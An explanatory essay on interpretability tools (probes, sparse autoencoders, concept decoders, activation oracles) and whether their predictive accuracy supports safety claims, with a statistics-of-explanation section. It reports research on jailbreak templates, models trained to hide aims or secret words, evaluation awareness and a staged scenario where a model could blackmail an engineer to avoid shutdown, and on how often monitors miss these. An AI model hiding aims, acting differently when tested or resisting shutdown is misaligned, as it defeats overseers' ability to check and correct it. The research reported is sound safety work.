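# Is predicting a model's behaviour enough for an interpretability explanation to support safety claims?

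## What concept decoders are, and what safety claims ask of them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Safety is part of the motive for applying it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. What a model writes about its own reasons is often a poor guide to how it reached an answer, so developers would like to examine the computation directly. Since about 2024, researchers have built tools that turn a model's internal numbers into ordinary sentences. They often judge these tools by how well the sentences predict something a researcher can check, such as the model's next reply. Researchers disagree about whether predicting well is enough to support a claim about safety.

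### From numbers to sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list using the lists at earlier positions. An *activation* is the list the model computes at one layer and one position. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model turns the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. Anyone who runs the model can print all of these numbers, but none of them is labelled.

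A *probe* is the simplest remedy: a small classifier that predicts one property from activations. To build one, researchers label a collection of texts (harmful request, harmless request), run the texts through the model and keep the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the plainest version, the linear probe. Training finds a list of weights w, as long as an activation, and the score for a text of n tokens is an average:

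score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, and w·xⱼ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A text whose score passes a chosen threshold counts as harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so running a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues' best probes did about as well as a full language model prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But somebody has to choose the property beforehand and label examples of it, and a probe for harmful requests gives no information about anything else.

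A *sparse autoencoder* removes the need to choose the property first. It learns a dictionary of directions, a direction being a fixed pattern of numbers that an activation can contain in a larger or smaller amount. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the general form. The tool rebuilds an activation h as a weighted sum:

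h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the dictionary's directions, the z's are the amounts of each, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeping nearly all the z's at zero, so that only a few directions are active at once. Researchers hope that each direction will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or the name of a city. To identify what a direction stands for, a person or another model reads the passages where it is most active and writes down what they have in common.

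That last step takes skill, and the result is less certain than the word "dictionary" suggests. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same autoencoder twice on the same model and data can produce different concepts. A label on a direction is therefore a hypothesis about one entry in one of several possible dictionaries.

A *concept decoder* is a trained system that reads the activations of one model, the *subject model*, and describes in concepts or sentences what that model represents or will do. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) further trained a copy of the subject model to take activations as input alongside text. The user gives this oracle some activations and types a question about them. One test used models that other researchers had trained to play the game Taboo by hinting at a secret word without saying it. Given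 activations from prompts that did not contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

Other designs differ in what they feed the decoder and how they train it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents two models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first compress the activations into a short list of concepts, then have a language model answer questions from that list.

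All of these systems use a second neural network to interpret the first, and nobody has interpreted the second. Karvonen and colleagues call their method "black-box interpretability" because it returns an answer without the reasoning behind it. They report that the oracle is often wrong and gives an answer even when its confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots that further training can create for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to report a concept can also mislead.

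### Four claims about one refusal

Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 requests like one for instructions on building a bomb. The model refused them, typically citing the user's safety. They then asked their decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or about itself, and about half the time its answer mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts on the list had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility, but also full stops and references to future events.

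The statement "the model refuses because of legal liability" can make at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw similar distinctions for the concept of sentiment, where predicting it, steering it and showing that the model itself relies on it each require a different test.

The weakest claim is that the concept is *readable*, meaning that a probe or decoder given only the activations can detect whether it is present with better-than-chance accuracy. Refusal is readable in this sense. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 matched sets of requests, in which each request that the models refuse on safety grounds has a near-copy that they answer. Across six models, probes distinguished the two with 82 to 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

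A decoder can read a concept accurately even when that concept doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at activations at two positions in the prompt. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the end of the prompt. The two usually agree, but a model sometimes refuses a request that its activations place among the harmless ones. Even a perfectly accurate reading of harmfulness would not explain that refusal.

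A stronger claim is that changing the concept would *change refusals*. To test this, researchers set an internal state to a chosen value and observe what the model does. Son and colleagues took the direction that separates refused requests from answered ones and added it to the activations of requests the models would normally answer. Refusals generally increased, sharply in a version of Llama but only slightly in a version of Gemma. This kind of intervention can fail for other concepts. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, but shifting the activations failed to correct it in all seven models tested.

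A safety claim can also be a counterfactual about a single case, for example that a particular refusal would not have happened without a certain internal state. An average over hundreds of prompts does not settle such a claim, because a model may have more than one route to the same refusal and may still refuse when one is removed. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found something similar in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers took 100 harmful instructions that the model had refused, steered it into compliance, and saved the compliant reasoning it wrote. They then gave the model that reasoning with the steering switched off, to measure the effect of the text alone. Refusal depended jointly on the activations and the written reasoning, so an explanation based on only one of them may identify a factor that a particular refusal did not need.

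Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also use refusal as their worked example in *Position*. They match these three claims to the rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the kind of evidence they need.

Finally, someone may claim that the pattern *will hold in deployment*, once the public is using the model. Any of the other claims can be true of the test cases and false of live traffic. Researchers call the difference between the two sets of cases distribution shift, and even a small, ordinary difference can matter. For example, models refuse some requests because they are dangerous and others because the answer is unknowable, as when a question concerns a person who does not exist, and the replies look much alike. Son and colleagues trained probes on the unknowable kind, and these scored about 95 or 96% on that kind but only 58 to 63% on the dangerous kind. Kramár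 and colleagues similarly found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

### What developers want to be able to say

Safety teams are interested in directions and dictionaries mainly as tools for supporting certain claims they want to make about a model.

To support the claim *this output should be flagged*, a probe has to be right often enough on real traffic, but nobody needs to know why its score went up. Google already runs probes on live Gemini traffic to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, though these flag the request before the model has replied. Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combined system had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars.

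The claim "this is why the model misbehaved" is causal, and it has to be right about the episode in question. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied a decoder to such conversations, and the decoder repeatedly described the user's first language as something other than English. This led the team to the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. The decoder's descriptions gave the team a lead, but the discovery in the data makes the explanation convincing.

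Developers would like to be able to say that a model has no hidden aim. To test tools for checking this, researchers plant an aim in a model and see whether an auditor can find it. Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden aim that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors with the decoder found the aim in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without it. That is a real advance in finding hidden aims, but auditors using the decoder still missed the aim more than 80% of the time, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

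To support the claim that a behaviour will not occur in use, developers put the model into staged situations before release, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and count how often it behaves badly. The count is informative only if the model would act the same way in a real situation. It might not if it has *evaluation awareness*, meaning it represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In a test of destructive actions during coding work, Anthropic's decoder gave signs of such awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. No one can check these readings against what the model really represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could show only that the readings drop, as expected, when researchers rewrite a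 test to look more realistic.

### The question and two answers to it

If a tool repeatedly predicts a model's behaviour correctly, is that enough reason to believe its explanation of that behaviour and to base a safety claim on it?

Huang and colleagues come close to answering yes. They note that interpretability tasks often have outcomes researchers can verify, and argue that when an assistant succeeds at such a task, "its competence implies understanding," because it must have learned something true about the model's internal structure.

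Others require more than accurate prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, agree that a valid explanation must make testable predictions, but they also require it to refer to things that exist inside the model and to trace a step-by-step causal chain from them to the behaviour. They warn that an explanation can sound plausible and still be a confabulation that corresponds to nothing in the model. Joshi and colleagues argue that accurate prediction alone establishes only a correlation between the activations and the behaviour, which could arise because something earlier in the computation produces both.

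## How concept decoders are trained and what their scores measure

Huang and colleagues' confidence in prediction comes from how they built their Predictive Concept Decoder, which the research organisation Transluce released in December 2025. Much interpretability research starts with a hypothesis about a model's internals and then looks for evidence. Huang and colleagues instead start with questions whose answers people can check, and train the decoder to answer them correctly. How much a good score reveals about the subject model therefore depends on what counted as a correct answer, which changes between stages of training.

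### The encoder and the decoder

The encoder compresses activations into concepts, and the decoder proper is the language model that answers the questions. The activations come from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about halfway through the model.

The encoder holds 32,768 directions, eight times as many as there are numbers in an activation. It scores each direction against the activation in the same way as a linear probe does, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. For the activation a at one token:

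c = TopK(W·a + b)

a′ = E·c

W contains the directions, and b contains a constant for each one. TopK discards all but 16 scores, and c is the resulting list. E then converts c back into 4,096 numbers, because the decoder takes its input in that form. This step is called re-embedding. W, b and E are learned during training.

The decoder is a copy of Llama with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that are the only ones training changes. The re-embedded numbers enter at the decoder's first layer, in positions where words would normally go, and the question follows as text. The decoder never receives the original activations.

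The encoder never receives the question. If it did, and the question was whether the model is about to refuse, the encoder could work out the answer itself and switch on one arbitrary entry for "yes" and another for "no". The decoder would score perfectly, but the list would be useless to a person. Without the question, the encoder has to pick 16 entries that are useful for many questions, and Huang and colleagues expect such a list to be closer to a general description of the activation.

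A separate automated procedure, like those used to label a sparse autoencoder's directions, generates the English labels on the entries. The decoder works from the numbers and never receives these labels, so an entry's label may not match how the decoder uses it. For instance, when the subject model had been told that a user was male, two of the relevant entries were labelled "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". The decoder can presumably extract "male" from such entries, but a person reading the list would have to guess that meaning.

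### What the training data reward

Pretraining uses FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each example is a passage of 48 tokens, cut into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. The subject model processes the prefix and the middle. The encoder compresses the activations from the middle, and the decoder has to predict the suffix, one token at a time, from the compressed activations and whatever part of the suffix has already gone by. The quantity that training reduces is

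Loss = −[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂) + … + log p(s₁₆)]

where p(sₜ) is the probability the decoder gave to the token that really came next at position t. If the decoder gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. The decoder never has the prefix, so anything it learns about the prefix has to come through the activations.

The pretraining loss measures how well the decoder predicts the text of a web page. Llama did not write that text and might have continued the passage quite differently, so the loss does not measure whether the decoder predicts Llama's behaviour. Huang and colleagues expected better results from training the decoder to match Llama's own probabilities for each next token. In their experiments this worked slightly worse, and the concepts' interpretability scores levelled off earlier, so they kept the web text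 as the target.

Pretraining probably still teaches the system something about Llama. The decoder gets information about the earlier text only through the activations, so the encoder has to learn how Llama stores that information. But knowing how a model stores what it has read isn't enough to explain why it acts as it does.

The second stage, finetuning, brings in the model's behaviour through a dataset called SynthSys, made up of conversations in which Llama has assumed something about the user, such as whether they are married or have a job. The researchers asked Llama several questions about each conversation and kept only the conversations in which all its answers fitted the same assumption. The decoder receives the compressed activations from the user's message and has to name the assumption. In one example, a system message, an instruction that precedes the conversation, told Llama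 that the user was a woman, and the user's message asked only about brain fog and poor concentration.

The encoder stays frozen during finetuning, so the list of concepts cannot adapt to these questions. Huang and colleagues trained on 78 of the 80 attributes and tested on the other two, gender and age. With 36 million tokens of pretraining or more, the decoder did about as well as an otherwise similar decoder that received the full activations, so 16 concepts per token were enough for this task. The paper acknowledges that the labels are noisy, since they rely on the consistency of what the model wrote as evidence of an internal state.

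### Where more data stopped helping

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the concepts improved with training. Their main measure, the auto-interp score, measures how well an entry's English description predicts when the entry is active. A second model is given only the description and predicts how active the entry will be on each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, averaged over 400 randomly chosen entries. It doesn't measure the entry's effect on the subject model's output.

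In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the dictionary's entries became inactive, meaning they no longer reached the top 16 for any token. The researchers added a second term to the loss that nudges inactive entries towards the current activation when they come close to the top 16. This kept more than 90% of the dictionary active, and the concepts continued to improve with more data, though the gains began to flatten somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens.

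To find out why the Predictive Concept Decoder levelled off, Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the same text. Those trained in the usual way, to reconstruct the activations, kept improving, and with 50 active concepts instead of 16 they overtook the decoder. The team trained others so that the subject model, running on the reconstructed activations, would give the same next-token probabilities as before. These levelled off much as the decoder had. The team suggests that matching outputs may be too easy a goal, because much of what an activation contains has little effect on the next few tokens, and a system can predict those tokens well without representing it. If so, a tool trained on prediction may stop learning about the model's internals while there is still plenty left to learn, and its loss would barely show this.

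### Jailbreaks, hints and injected concepts

The most interesting tests concern behaviour that the subject model does not report when asked. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. The researchers took 50 harmful actions, such as robbing a bank, and put each into three templates. In the *Dream* template, a student dreams of a lesson on the harmful topic and the model has to fill in the teacher's instructions. The researchers gave the decoder the activations from the prompt alone, asked it variants of "What is the assistant thinking about right now?", and used another model to judge whether the answer mentioned the harmful action.

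On *Dream*, the decoder mentioned it 50% of the time, while every other method, including prompting Llama itself, stayed below 30%. On *3 Words*, a template that splits the action into separate words and hides them in a storytelling game, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the decoder's score, even though the decoder had never trained on uncompressed input.

Huang and colleagues call this score "awareness", but it only measures how often the decoder names the dangerous topic. They tried three wordings of the question and reported the highest-scoring one for each method and template. Every method had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is fair enough, but the absolute figures are probably somewhat high. They also sampled Llama's replies to each prompt until one complied, up to ten times, and dropped the few prompts for which none did. Some of the remaining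 prompts may have drawn several refusals first, from exactly the same activations. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the decoder can distinguish a jailbreak that will succeed from one that will fail, which a safety team would need to know if it wanted advance warning.

The test on secret hints has a firmer basis, because the researchers knew why Llama answered correctly before they consulted any decoder. They first asked it for the 9,950th prime number and each of the next 49, and confirmed that it could not answer correctly. They then added a hint containing the answer, described it as a "top-secret shortcut", and told the model to pretend that it had worked the number out. Llama answered correctly with the hint, so the hint explains its success.

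When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever method. Decoders revealed the hint far more often. The Predictive Concept Decoder with its bottleneck removed did best, closely followed by a decoder that never had one. With the bottleneck in place, the system performed poorly until it had been pretrained on 72 million tokens. One sample answer, "Yes, it's using a top-secret shortcut", repeats the wording of the prompt, so a decoder might have passed just by recovering the prompt's text from the activations.

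For the third test, the researchers injected a concept into the model. For each of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, they wrote pairs of short passages, one suggesting the concept and the other similar but unrelated to it. The difference between their activations gave a direction for the concept. The researchers added this direction to Llama's activations on the message "Hi.", which contains no clue to the concept, and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The decoder had never trained on altered activations, but it named the injected concept much more often than Llama itself or the decoder without a bottleneck did. Some of its failures were odd. When "dog" was injected, it once answered that the assistant was thinking about the concept of a virtual assistant.

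### A dictionary that scores well on one test and badly on another

Huang and colleagues tested whether the encoder and decoder had to be trained together. They replaced the encoder with their best ordinary sparse autoencoder, froze it, and trained only the decoder. This version did poorly on the questions about users.

The same autoencoder did better than the Predictive Concept Decoder's own encoder at identifying injected concepts. For each injected direction, Huang and colleagues looked up the 16 most similar entries in each one's dictionary and had a model judge whether their descriptions fitted the concept. Both dictionaries usually contained at least one related entry, but the autoencoder's descriptions were relevant more often. They conclude that standard autoencoders may still be the best dictionaries for studying activations.

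The two results point in different directions, so question-answering accuracy does not measure how well a dictionary describes the model. The difference comes from the training. Joint training fits the list to a copy of Llama, which can learn to draw conclusions from entries whose labels mean little to a person. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the activation, regardless of who or what will use the list. A safety team would therefore choose the jointly trained encoder to get correct answers, but might well choose the autoencoder to inspect the concepts itself.

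The comparison is limited because the injection test looked up dictionary entries directly, without a decoder, and covered 58 concepts in a single small model. But the researchers do not treat their concepts as the "true" structure of the model's representations either. They say that linear directions are useful because they give a compressed summary that people can inspect.

### Decoders without a bottleneck

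The decoder that received the activations whole in these comparisons follows an older design from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which adapted systems that learn to answer questions about images by replacing the images with activations. The training data came from conversations in which an instruction told the model to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder received activations from part of the conversation and had to answer questions about the trait, for example what tone the assistant would take. Sometimes the activations came only from the user's message, so the decoder had to rely on traces the instruction had left there.

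The right answer in this case comes from the instruction. Nobody measured whether the model's activations represented the trait at each position the decoder read. If they did not, the decoder could only guess the answer, and training would still reward it for guessing correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues kept the design but trained on more kinds of data. Their Activation Oracles learn from Pan and colleagues' questions, from yes-or-no questions based on seven existing datasets (is this review positive, is this statement true), and from a task that needs no labels. In that task, the oracle receives the activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the full set of about a million examples took only 10 hours on one high-end chip. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle did best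 when trained on all three kinds of data.

The oracle receives each activation v by addition, at a position where the prompt has a placeholder. If h is the oracle's own activation at that position, the new one is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars denote the length of a vector, so v is scaled to the length of h. Pan and colleagues overwrote h instead. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that when Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting h, the lengths grew by about five orders of magnitude during training. A small drawback of scaling v is that the oracle cannot tell how long the original activation was.

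The oracles' main tests were audits of models that other researchers had altered to hide something. Some of these, the Taboo models, hint at a secret word. Others had learned to follow an encoded instruction without mentioning it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another audit used models further trained on bad advice, such as advice about risky investments. The researchers gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after that training. An auditing agent using the oracle's descriptions could typically name the subject of the bad advice but did not notice anything wrong with the model more generally. Most of these models behaved normally outside their one subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

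These results are more impressive than they look, because the oracle had trained only on activations from the unaltered models and the secrets had never appeared in its training data. The researchers also wrote two wordings of each question and chose between them on a separate set of prompts, which is stricter than reporting the best wording on the test itself. Accuracy could be low, though, when the secret had to come entirely from the altered model's weights. In one test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. Oracles for the three open-weight models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The open-weight models themselves could answer more than 80% when asked directly.

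### The revised recipe and what the scores hide

By 2026 users were complaining that oracles invented details and gave answers too vague to be wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, partly blamed the training questions, which often asked for details that the activations probably did not contain. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split pieces of the subject model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the activations from the first half. Because the correct answers come from what the subject model went on to write, this training is closer to predicting behaviour than anything in the original recipe.

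Changing the questions helped more than any other step, raising the score on the team's new tests, where pure guessing scores zero, from 0.244 to 0.310. The full recipe, which scored 0.435, also gives the oracle five neighbouring layers at once instead of one, replaces web pages with the subject model's own writing in the token-prediction task, and doubles the strength of the activations fed to the oracle. Doubling the strength hardly affected the overall score but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. The researchers describe the oracles as marginally more capable and substantially more usable, but say they still hallucinate frequently.

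Their notes on measurement are at least as useful as the recipe. On a test of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. It answered "No" to nearly everything, but the probability it gave to "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct. AUC captures this pattern by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The same oracle's AUC was 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

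The same tool, on the same cases, can therefore look worthless by its accuracy and rather good by its AUC, and both figures are correct. The AUC shows that the oracle's output contains the information, while the accuracy shows how often a user would be right if they relied on its answers. To use the oracle as an alarm, someone would still have to choose a threshold and check that it holds on new cases.

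An oracle's accuracy also depends on how many activations it receives. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The second score was higher than the model's own when it was asked with the full text in view. Asking repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers can also improve accuracy. In one version of the Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only about a fifth of the cases met that threshold.

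A low score may also occur because the oracle fails to describe a concept that the activations represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* calls an oracle's ability to put a represented concept into words "verbalizability". A score alone does not show whether that ability failed or the concept was missing from the activations.

How good a decoder's score is also depends on what it is compared with. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested a newer oracle, built for Qwen3.6-27B, on detecting sycophancy, lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour. The oracle's average AUC was 0.796, while a more capable model that read only the transcript reached 0.828. Karvonen and colleagues had similarly found that simply prompting a model worked well in a small experiment on hallucination. Access to activations could improve predictions, but current oracles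 do not always benefit from it.

### Competence and understanding

The case for prediction does not depend on today's scores. Bauer and colleagues place all of these tools in a line of research that Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote both the LatentQA and Predictive Concept Decoder papers, calls scalable end-to-end interpretability. The idea is to find a task that no system could do well without learning something important about a network's internals, and to train an assistant on it with as much data and computing power as possible. People then need the assistant's knowledge in a form they can use, and the short list of concepts is one way to provide it.

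Huang and colleagues' claim that competence implies understanding also assumes that success requires having learned something true about the model. Similarly, someone who can reliably predict what a complicated machine will do in new situations probably knows something about how it works, even if they explain it badly.

This argument has several strengths. A person who inspects a network by hand can settle on a plausible but wrong explanation and never find out, whereas a prediction can be tested, and training on millions of predictions penalises many wrong ideas. The method also needs no prior theory of how the network represents things. It can grow with the models it studies, which matters if they are becoming too complex for people to analyse by hand. Transluce has since made this approach its programme. Its *Research* page describes training "Oversight Foundation Models", specialised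 systems that are superhuman at answering questions about other models' behaviour.

Success far from the training data is the best evidence for the argument. The Predictive Concept Decoder named injected concepts after training only on unaltered activations, and the oracles found secrets in models they had not been trained on. Memorised associations between prompts and answers would not easily produce either result, so these systems had learned something about the activations that generalised beyond the training data.

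But "something true" is a modest conclusion, because any understanding is in the assistant's trained weights, and the user sees only a sentence. A decoder might predict refusals by tracking one feature of the activations, then cite another when asked for a reason. The bottleneck reduces this mismatch, since every answer has to draw on a few concepts that a person can look up. It doesn't eliminate the mismatch, because the decoder is a whole language model and also uses its own knowledge of which things usually occur together.

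*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a later paper, comes close to testing the argument directly. It describes an "observer", a new role that shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. For part of the training data, the researchers sampled five replies to each prompt and had another model write questions and answers from them, so that the observer learned to predict what the assistant typically does. The observer's average AUC was 0.907, well above the oracle's. Two larger models from other developers, trained on the same questions and answers but without the assistant's weights, reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that access to the assistant's own computation helps. It probably does, but these two models also did worse than the transcript reader, which had no such training. The training may therefore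 have suited them badly.

Even so, the researchers leave open whether the observer interprets the assistant's internal states. During training, they checked it only against visible behaviour, and they accept that it "may simply be learning to model the assistant's behavior". They suggest testing this by manipulating internal states directly.

The tasks that Huang and colleagues propose for future assistants involve intervening on a model's internals. One assistant would receive a description of a behaviour, choose neurons to switch off, and earn a reward if that behaviour changed and others did not. Another would transfer a trait from one run of a model to another by copying part of its activations. Predicting the results of an intervention before anyone carries it out would be a similar task. Doing these tasks well would demonstrate causal knowledge of what changes the model's behaviour.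 The observer's training includes a mild version, in which it estimates how likely a behaviour would be if someone edited the prompt. Its reward depends on how close the estimate is to the rate in real samples.

The argument from competence is most convincing for tasks on which the Predictive Concept Decoder never trained. It was trained to continue web pages and to name what a model had assumed about a user. Doing well at those tasks requires extracting information from the activations, which a system can do without identifying which of that information the model goes on to use.

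## Explaining and predicting as different aims in statistics

Philosophers of science argued through the 1950s and 1960s, long before language models, about whether predicting a system amounts to explaining it. Statisticians later worked out how a model can predict well but explain poorly, or the reverse. Their results apply to models fitted to data in general, including concept decoders.

### The thesis that explanation and prediction share one form

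Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. In one of their examples, the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water dips before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. Anyone who knew these laws and facts beforehand could have predicted the dip. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened when someone gives the argument.

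This became known as the symmetry thesis. If it were true, a decoder that reliably predicted refusals from general regularities in a model's activations would already contain what is needed to explain them.

Philosophers soon found counterexamples, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. In the best known, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun is at angle θ above the horizon. Geometry gives s = h / tan θ, which explains the shadow's length. The same geometry gives h = s · tan θ, which predicts the pole's height perfectly, but nobody thinks the pole is that tall because of its shadow. In another example, from Wesley Salmon, a man regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so the prediction that he won't is certain to be right, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't.

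The barometer is a closer analogy for the problem with decoders. A sharp fall in its reading predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure produces both. Pushing the needle down by hand would not cause a storm. More accurate readings would improve the forecast, but the needle still would not be a cause of the weather.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel split the thesis into two claims and defended only one, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven had objected that syphilis explains paresis, a brain disease with no other cause, even though few people with syphilis develop it. Hempel replied that because few do, syphilis alone does not explain paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning a lottery.

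Hempel left open the converse claim, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. His test case was Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that are an early sign of measles. A doctor who finds them can predict a high fever, but the spots do not explain the fever. Hempel suggested that the spots might not always precede measles, since a small local injection of the virus could perhaps produce them without the full disease. If so, the rule linking spots to fever is not a true law. But this reply depends on an imagined experiment, and records of ordinary patients, however many, would not contain that case.

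The claim Hempel defended supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand that explanations of a model make testable predictions. Huang and colleagues infer understanding from successful prediction, so they need at least some form of the converse.

### Shmueli's four differences

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, brought the distinction into statistical practice. She defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. Researchers who want to explain usually start from a theory about constructs such as trust or poverty, which they cannot measure directly, so they choose measurable stand-ins and fit a model to those. An explanatory model has to match the causal structure of the theory, whereas a predictive model only has to relate the measurements to each other.

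The most basic difference is that explaining is about causation, while predicting can rely on association alone. Suppose researchers want to know whether health insurance makes people see a doctor more often. They have to account for how healthy people are, because health may affect both who buys insurance and who needs a doctor. If they only wanted to predict the number of visits, they could use insurance status whether or not it has any effect.

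Explanatory modelling also starts from theory, while predictive modelling usually starts from data. Shmueli's example is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict users' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. The winners compressed the ratings into components with no obvious meaning and blended many models. The team from AT&T's research lab, which later formed part of the winning team, also tried adding facts about each film, such as its actors and director. A researcher asking why people like certain films would need these facts, which carried real information about taste, but adding them did not improve the team's best models.

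A third difference is that researchers use explanatory models to test hypotheses about what has already happened, while they use predictive models to forecast future outcomes from only what is known at the time. Today's oil price may help explain today's air fares, but predicting next month's fares in the same way requires a forecast of next month's oil price. One explanatory study of eBay auctions left out the number of bidders because the bidders' own choices determine it. Forecasters working during an auction use the number so far because it helps them predict the final price.

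The remaining difference concerns bias, the error from using the wrong model, and variance, the error from estimating a model on limited data. People who want to explain try above all to avoid bias, while those who want to predict care about the total of the two errors and may accept some bias to reduce variance.

### How a wrong model can predict better than the true one

Shmueli demonstrates this trade-off in an appendix. Suppose an outcome y really depends on two factors:

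y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

Here ε is random noise with variance σ². An analyst has n cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both factors have an average of zero and a variance of one, with a correlation of ρ between them. The expected prediction error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome in new cases, and it has three parts:

expected error = noise + squared bias + estimation variance

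No model can remove the noise. For new cases with the same factor values as the old ones, each coefficient that the analyst estimates adds σ²/n to the error on average. The true model has two coefficients and no bias:

true model: σ² + 2σ²/n

Now the analyst drops x₂. This saves one coefficient, and because the factors are correlated, x₁ can stand in for much of what is missing. The part of x₂ that x₁ cannot reproduce has a variance of 1 − ρ², so leaving it out adds a squared bias of β₂²(1 − ρ²):

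smaller model: σ² + σ²/n + β₂²(1 − ρ²)

The smaller model therefore predicts better whenever

nβ₂²(1 − ρ²) < σ²

This is the simplest case of a general result that Shmueli takes from *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models* (Wu, Harris and McAuley, 2007). Dropping a real cause is most likely to improve prediction when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the cause has a weak effect, or the factors are highly correlated.

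With 50 cases, a correlation of 0.9, a coefficient β₂ of 0.3 and a noise variance of 1, the left side is 50 × 0.09 × 0.19 = 0.855. This is below 1, so the smaller model predicts better. But its coefficient on x₁ is too high by ρβ₂ = 0.27 on average, because x₁ also stands in for the omitted x₂. The inequality does not contain β₁, so the smaller model predicts better even if x₁ has no effect on y. In that case, an analyst who read the smaller model as an explanation would expect raising x₁ by one unit to raise y by 0.27 on average, but y would not change.

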